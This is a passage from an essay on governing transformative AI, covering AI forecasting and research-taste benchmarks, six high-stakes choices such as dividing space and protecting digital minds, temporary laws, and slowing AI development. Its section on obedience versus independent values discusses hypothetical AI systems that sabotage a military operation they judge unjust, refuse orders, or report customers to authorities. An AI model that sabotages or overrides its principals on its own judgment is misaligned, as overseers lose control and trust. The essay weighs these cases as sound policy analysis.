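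In Payne's games, the models made the decisions themselves, and nobody could die. The result may also depend on how the scenario was written, and stronger models have come out since. A human leader with an AI adviser could reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy has only 20 minutes, which leaves time for little more than choosing from an adviser's list of options. If every option is an escalation, his power to veto would do little to prevent one.

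### Good forecasts, weaker judgment

AI advice is already very good on questions whose answers will soon be known. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of its ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. On the 99 questions both teams answered, the bots scored an average of 1.25 points lower than the professionals. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

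By summer, the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing advisers carefully also mattered more than having many, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals.

The evidence from a second contest is similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have excellent forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come with a market price that reflects what other people expect, and a program can do well by staying close to it. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Parity with experts may therefore partly reflect the skill of the people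 who set the price. AI predicting how a division of galaxies will turn out would not have this help, because no market yet gives a useful price for such a question.

AI does much worse on questions that nothing will settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

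This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, and almost none of the models clearly beat guessing. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals came from different research questions.

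TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research is worth doing. The experts' estimated agreement was 53 percent before they talked, 68 percent for confident scores after discussion, and 77 percent after filtering for the pairs with the widest gaps in score, so the test consists of fairly clear cases. On the hardest choices, where a principal would most want advice, people may not agree enough for anyone to measure whether an AI's advice is good.

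The weakness does not extend to all research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, see the results and decide what to try next. A separate program wrote all the code, so the test measured judgment rather than programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results using less than half as much computing for experiments, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the people did. With only eight problems, the computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

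In TasteVal, the model soon learns from an experiment whether its idea was bad, and developers can use such results to train the next model. Developers have no such signal for choosing a research direction, let alone a constitution for a galaxy. Skill at one kind of task also may not carry over easily to another. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author remarks that models would probably be much stronger by now if getting better at one hard-to-verify research task made them better at others.

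### What obedient AI would leave to the principal

The same division between questions of fact and questions of purpose runs through all six choices.

| Choice | What obedient AI would help with | What it would leave to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Resources of the solar system | Forecasting how fast space industry will grow; detecting secret mining | Whether to accept a limit that binds mainly the leader |
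| Star systems and galaxies | Predicting who would own what under each rule; finding trades | Whether people not yet born should get a share |
| Digital minds | Gathering evidence about what they feel; drafting voting rules that copying cannot exploit | How much their interests count when they conflict with people's |
| The first organization to control transformative AI | Finding gaps in the charter; searching models for secret loyalties | Whether to hand back power on the agreed date |
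| A settlement between states | Estimating what each side would get from fighting; drafting and checking terms | What to give countries that have nothing to bargain with |
| AI-enforced commitments | Testing a treaty against thousands of unlikely cases | Whether to bind people who never agreed to it |

Good advice should help most when the other parties can push back. A government that claims too much of the solar system may start a war, and an AI can show it that a smaller claim would serve it better. But people not yet born and minds not yet built can't retaliate as Russia or Japan could, so a selfish principal would have little reason to look after them, even with excellent advice. An AI could describe their interests vividly, and many leaders might respond, but others would understand those interests and still not want to act on them.

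### When mistakes multiply

Several moderately good decisions could still add up to a poor future. MacAskill and Moorhouse have suggested a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people handle each of several separate challenges. If people handle six choices at 80 percent each, they get

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26,

or about a quarter of the possible value. At 90 percent each they get 53 percent, and at 95 percent about 74 percent.

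Multiplying the scores for each choice makes sense when each choice scales the benefit of the others. Suppose people put 80 percent of the galaxies to good use, and the minds there have lives 80 percent as good as they could be. The result is 64 percent of the possible value. If people used all the galaxies but filled them with suffering workers, using them all would do no good.

The model's assumption that performance on one challenge is independent of performance on the others is much harder to accept, because the same few governments will make several of the choices, with advice from the same few AI models. Suppose the people in charge are equally likely to be wise, scoring 95 percent on every choice, or foolish, scoring 65 percent. The average score on each choice is still 80 percent. Wise leaders would get 74 percent of the possible value and foolish ones 8 percent, for an average of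 41 percent. If each choice were instead equally likely to be handled wisely or foolishly, independently of the others, the average would be 26 percent.

Improving something that affects all six choices also helps much more than improving one choice alone. If the chance of making one choice well rises from 80 to 85 percent, the chance of making all six well rises from 26 to 28 percent. If all six rise to 85 percent, it reaches 38 percent. As MacAskill points out, this is a strong argument for better advisers and leaders. It is just as strong a reason to worry about one flattering model that advises everybody.

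One choice can also fix or undo the results of another. If the first organization hands power back on time, a later legislature may be able to correct a bad law on digital minds. But if its chief executive makes himself dictator, the quality of the treaty on asteroids hardly matters. The solar system is also only one of a vast number of star systems within reach, so wasting all of its resources would directly lose almost none of the total. How those resources are divided matters because it affects who has the power to decide about the rest. The six choices therefore should not have equal weight, and the 26 percent figure is best read as a warning about how quickly ordinary mistakes could add up.

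### Between obedience and independent values

Developers can choose something between an AI that always obeys and one that acts on its own idea of the good.

The mildest change is an AI that objects before it obeys. It would tell the president that her treaty gives nothing to digital minds, ask whether she meant that, and then do as she decides. This takes her a few minutes and keeps her in charge. MacAskill and Davidson think such changes are realistic because few users would switch to another company's AI over a slightly annoying reminder. The objection would help a principal who had overlooked something, but it wouldn't affect one who had thought about it and did not care.

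An AI could also refuse some orders. In August 1991, Soviet coup leaders ordered the Alpha Group, an elite unit, to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin and the opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. AI soldiers built to obey the coup leaders would have attacked. To refuse, an AI only needs to recognize certain acts as wrong, which is easier than knowing what a good society looks like.

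Another of MacAskill and Davidson's Cold War cases is harder to classify. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov got a satellite warning of American missiles. His protocol required him to report an attack, but he judged the alarm false and did not pass it on. An AI that strictly followed the protocol would have reported an attack. But no Soviet leader wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake, so an obedient AI with good judgment might have done what Petrov did. Part of what people hope to get from ethical AI is really a better understanding of what the principal wants.

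Some dangers arise even when nobody tells an AI to do anything wrong. In another example from MacAskill and Davidson, an AI that manages a company's deliveries notices that a member of a doomsday cult is collecting DNA samples and laboratory equipment. An AI trained only to do its job would deliver the parcels, while one trained to be a good citizen would call the authorities. Most people would prefer the second AI, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose AI handles 100 million orders a year, 100 of them belong to real plots, and it wrongly suspects one innocent order in a thousand. It would then report about 100,000 innocent customers, or a thousand for every real case.

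Refusals can also backfire. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a model of excellent character that reasonably concludes a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president calls the model a dangerous ideological weapon, and the army switches to a competitor's purely obedient one. In their alternative, both political parties have helped write the model's rules, and everyone knows in advance when it will assist the military. The model helps with the operation and stays in use. A model that sometimes refuses is therefore more likely to stay in use if its refusals are few, public and predictable, but it will sometimes help with things it should not.

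The law is an obvious source of predictable rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt and Caputo, 2026) argues for designing AI around legal rules and concepts. It also lists what researchers would have to work out first, including which laws a particular system should follow and how to test whether it follows them. One advantage of laws is that legislatures write them rather than AI companies. But laws are least useful for the six choices, because most of those are about what the law should be. Existing law does not settle who owns a mined asteroid, and where it covers digital minds at all, it mostly treats them as property. A dictator who controls the legislature can also make his orders legal.

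Compromise alignment, in which powerful parties agree beforehand on how AI will behave, could help rivals as well as fellow citizens. In MacAskill and Davidson's example, a country six months behind its rival has less reason to threaten the rival's data centers if both countries' AI follows a constitution that the two negotiated and can check. But the powerful parties negotiating such a constitution have good reason to forbid AI from deposing their own governments and much less reason to protect people who cannot threaten them.

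Some critics think all of this addresses the wrong problem. In the discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, one reader objects that alignment is hard and that people would do better to buy more time. One reply is that work on character makes sense for those who think there is a real chance that alignment won't be too difficult. The middle positions do share a technical risk with ambitious alignment. An AI that refuses its principal in rare cases must identify those cases correctly, and an AI that has learned to refuse too often is harder to correct than one that always obeys.

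### Can AI become good at philosophy?

Some of these choices depend on philosophical questions, such as how much weight a digital mind's interests deserve and whether unborn people have a claim to galaxies. If AI could make real progress on these questions, even a perfectly obedient AI could give the people it serves better answers than any human adviser could, provided they asked.

MacAskill would like to go further and build AI that is uncertain about morality and wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He argues that giving AI good methods of moral reflection is easier than giving it good values, because an AI with somewhat faulty methods can still notice and correct its errors. But he doubts that companies will build such AI. They want models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial, and an AI that might reason its way to surprising conclusions is also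 harder to control.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes an attempt to measure how well AI reasons about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle. The index combines three tests. In the main one, which makes up 60 percent of the score, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and the index compares their ratings with human ones. The second checks whether separate copies of a model give consistent answers to related questions. For example, a model should never assign a higher probability to A and B both being true than to A being true. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of one's own behavior or dealings with near copies of oneself.

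Random guessing scores 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that perfect answers would score about 91 rather than 100, because human ratings vary. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the limit of the main test within about a year.

An optimist can read this trend as real progress in philosophical reasoning. Judging arguments is much of what philosophers do, and models already get nearly all the decision-theory questions right. An AI that reliably found the strongest objection to a treaty would help its principal a great deal, even if it couldn't discover the moral truth.

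A skeptic can answer that the main test measures agreement with a few people. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, though the few other raters agreed with Cooper fairly well. A model could learn to predict one careful philosopher's ratings without being able to tell when that philosopher was wrong. The consistency test is also limited, because a fanatic can be perfectly consistent. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about this problem for years, argues that people do not understand how they make philosophical progress. This makes it hard to train an AI to make such progress, or to tell real progress from persuasive writing.

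A competent AI might also be unable to answer some of these questions. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is good to create more happy beings, and an AI that understood every argument better than they do might still find the question open. Its principal would then have to choose without a settled answer or leave the question to people who might later have one.

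## Can the choices be postponed or made temporary, and at what cost?

A president who cannot tell which division of the galaxies is fair could put off the decision, or agree to a division that expires. Later governments with better AI might choose more wisely. Delay helps only if the problem can wait and people can still solve it once they have better advice.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

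Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) proposes a test for which problems can be left to superintelligence. Some work clearly should wait. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, a company gains little by searching by hand today, because the new methods will overtake its results. But people can't wait if the problem arrives before superintelligence does. For example, an executive might use a much weaker AI to seize power and then control every stronger one. People also can't wait if the problem arrives late but the chance to deal with it comes early.

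Early chances to shape these choices disappear for several reasons. Rules written while the stakes are low can remain in force after the stakes rise. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has hardly changed in almost sixty years. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for years, so voters and boards may choose the people who will direct superintelligence well before the technology exists. People also agree to share power more readily before they know who will have it. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but once it becomes clear who could, those people will resist any limits.

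The test gives mixed answers for the six choices.

| Choice | Can the decision wait? | What has to happen early |
|---|---|---|
| Resources of the solar system | Permanent title to whole asteroids can; rules for the first mines cannot | A limit on claims while nobody knows who will lead |
| Star systems and galaxies | Yes, for a very long time | A ban on launches before anyone is able to launch |
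| Digital minds | Voting rights can; protection from suffering cannot | Basic protections before industries depend on owning such minds |
| The first organization to control transformative AI | No, because its AI must obey somebody from the first day | An interim charter with a date for handing power back |
| A settlement between states | Shares of distant resources can; a deal to prevent war cannot | Promises to share power before one side is clearly ahead |
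| AI-enforced commitments | Mostly, since people can always bind themselves later | A norm that such commitments expire |

Decisions about distant space are the easiest to postpone, but a postponement is hard to arrange because a single launch could end it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, either for a time or unless the launch has wide approval. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill adds that such a clause in a new space treaty might meet little resistance now, since most diplomats don't expect it to matter. A limit on mining could also take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

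A settlement between states is the choice least suited to delay, because the declining side will have little to bargain with once power has shifted.

### What waiting costs

The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates the loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of what spacecraft could reach. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent out of reach, and the loss would reach 1 percent only after 50 million years. These proportions are nearly the same for slow ships as for fast ones. They depend on the standard theory that the expansion is accelerating, which some evidence calls into question.

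A year's delay would lose three galaxies, which is enormous in absolute terms, but Ord argues that we should judge the loss as a proportion. By his reasoning, a year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves the ships' speed, the chance of surviving until launch, or what people do in each galaxy by one part in five billion. A thousand years of careful thought would lose one part in five million of the galaxies.

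The chance that waiting never ends adds a much larger expected loss than the delay itself. If a ban on leaving the solar system had a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance would equal the loss from waiting 50 million years.

Delaying AI itself would do more urgent harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Postponing claims to galaxies would lead to almost none, so people can take more time to think about space without holding back medicine.

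### Laws that expire

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that any constitution or law should lapse after 19 years unless people renewed it. He based the number on mortality tables, which showed that about half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time.

Madison replied that expiring laws would make property rights less secure and set off a fight each time an expiry date came near. He also thought later generations owe something for the improvements they inherit. Jefferson's argument would be weaker in a society that had ended aging, because the people who approved a law might still be alive centuries later. But they could still have been wrong, which is the main reason for a review after transformative AI.

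MacAskill recommends these clauses for any major new law or institution, especially those covering AI rights, the use of space and the governance of an AGI project. He thinks nobody yet knows enough to choose well in these areas. The clauses can also make agreement easier, as Intelsat's interim rules did.

A 20-year term may be far too long if a century of change happens in ten years. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. For example, a treaty could lapse once the world has done as much computing as it would do in 20 years at the rate on the day of signing. If that rate grows 2.5-fold a year, the treaty will last less than four years. Reviews would then come sooner when AI is changing the world faster. But legislators would still think at human speed, and might face reviews too often to take them seriously. A government that disliked the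 treaty could also run pointless calculations to end it sooner, and one that liked it could hide some of its computers to prolong it.

#### A treaty with a review

Suppose a treaty has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 a year and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. On average it is worth 4 a year, so a permanent treaty is worth 400 over a century.

Now add a review after ten years that drops a bad treaty 90 percent of the time and mistakenly loses a good one 5 percent of the time. Having no treaty is worth nothing either way. The first ten years are worth 40 as before. Over the other 90 years, good treaties that survive add 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 × 90 = 598.5, and bad ones that survive subtract 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 × 90 = 27. The total is

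40 + 598.5 − 27 = 611.5,

or about half as much again as the permanent treaty. Permanence wins only if the review would lose a good treaty more than about 39 percent of the time.

The review must also be able to end a bad treaty. Those who benefit from the treaty will defend it, and they may be stronger after ten years. If the review ends a good treaty 5 percent of the time, it must end a bad one at least 12 percent of the time to be worth having. A review that the main beneficiary can veto might not reach that rate.

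Losing a good treaty may also be much worse than never having had one. If the loss led to war, the years afterwards would be worth far less than nothing. In this example, permanence becomes the better choice once losing a good treaty does more than 67 a year in harm, nearly seven times what the treaty was worth. Losing a ban on nuclear attack could quite possibly do that much harm, but it is hard to believe that losing a formula for sharing asteroids would. Negotiators could therefore put the two in separate agreements, so that a quarrel over asteroids would not end the peace.

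### Reflection before irreversible steps

Some philosophers favor a "long reflection", a pause longer than any treaty's review period in which a secure civilization would work out its values before taking irreversible steps. Toby Ord proposed it in *The Precipice*, and William MacAskill has written that it would be worth taking "many centuries" to settle such questions before people fix their values or spread to the stars.

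MacAskill's newer idea, "viatopia", is a society at an intermediate stage on the way to a good future. It would have whatever it needed to steer itself well, including peace, wealth, scientific knowledge, good collective decisions and a wide range of options. Formally, a society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A long reflection might be one way to run such a society.

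Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-hearted" liberalism. They think each sounds liberal in theory but could lead to illiberal rule in practice. Their example against viatopia compares two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals permanently seizes power, with a 20 percent chance of reaching a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. In the other, markets and democracy continue, and are certain to reach 45 percent. The coup is worth 10 percent on average, but it is the only strategy that could meet the formal definition of viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which strategy follows from MacAskill's idea.

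A supporter can answer that the definition describes a kind of society and doesn't imply that people should take every gamble that might reach it. Someone who cares about expected value would choose the 45 percent. This reply defends the idea in theory, but a movement devoted to reaching a threshold might still attract people who would take the gamble.

Goldstein and Salib object that economic growth would disrupt the long reflection. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which would transform society while it was still preparing for change. They conclude that to hold a 200-year reflection, society would first have to block even modest growth, perhaps by banning AI development and the settlement of space.

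A narrower pause that barred people only from leaving the solar system would restrict growth much less. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as people use now, so energy use could grow by 3 percent a year for a thousand years before reaching that limit. Only an industrial explosion would reach it within decades. But supporters of delay often want to restrict claims to resources inside the solar system too. MacAskill estimates that leaving those resources alone would lower the ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold. Goldstein and Salib's objection is therefore much stronger against this broader pause.

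They also ask what a long reflection would add, since liberal societies have argued about how to live for centuries. It would add a short list of steps that nobody could take until it ended. Somebody would need the power to prevent those steps, which might take as much surveillance as putting a nightwatchman on every probe. Democracies already accept some international inspection, for example of nuclear plants, but a long reflection would need inspection everywhere and for much longer.

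An AI could do the reflecting instead, perhaps doing millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. If people disliked its conclusions, Goldstein and Salib see only two options. A government could impose the conclusions, which would be illiberal, or the AI could argue for them in public like anyone else and probably persuade few people. Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people of unwelcome facts. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Changing someone's mind about what is valuable could be much harder, because the AI would have fewer facts to point to.

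### Slowing AI itself

Slowing AI would postpone all six choices. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They said that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

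Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues during the pause, and so does most progress. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead while giving everyone else hardly any extra time.

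Amodei also proposes a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company that trained a much better model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each version would delay two milestones. It also includes a separate estimate for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

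| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also depend on the assumption that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Even a 60-day wait would gain months rather than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September, because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

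Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years and would therefore require a deal with China like the one in *AI 2040*. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down slightly. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would hold back the technology's benefits. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions.

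MacAskill is more hopeful about cooperation on slowing AI than the usual prisoner's dilemma would suggest, because spies would probably find out if a rival sped up, and each country could respond. If a country gains 1 for each month it cheats undetected, and loses 1 for each month after its rival stops cooperating too, cheating benefits it only if the undetected months outnumber the later ones. This reasoning fails if a few months' head start decides the contest, which an intelligence explosion might make possible. Countries would have to agree on the slowdown, and on how to check it, before AI progress became that fast.

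### Who gains from delay

Countries that are behind gain most from delay because it gives them time to catch up. A ban on claims in space, for example, would help Brazil more than the United States. MacAskill thinks that even the leaders in Washington and Beijing might want a slower intelligence explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months could remove them from power. Delay harms sick people, as well as poor people who would have benefited from growth.

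Delay also benefits whoever governs in the meantime. If an AI project's interim board stays in charge until its members agree on permanent rules, they have a reason to prolong the talks. Temporary arrangements often last for this kind of reason, or because people get used to them. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years. The tax still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always does. This may be only because the country still needs the money, but it shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a law will be temporary.

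A ban on leaving the solar system could become permanent more easily than a tax could. If ten powers each had to approve lifting the ban, and each was independently 90 percent likely to agree, the chance of all ten agreeing would be only 35 percent. AI systems built to enforce the ban could do so indefinitely. During a long ban, people could design digital minds that did not want to leave, and those minds might eventually outvote everyone who wanted to.

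A ban that ended automatically on a fixed date would avoid most of this, but every power would know when the race was due to start and could spend the years beforehand building ships. The negotiators could prevent that by agreeing on a rule for dividing space that would apply if nobody had found a better one by the deadline. They would then have to make, at least provisionally, the choice they had wanted to postpone.
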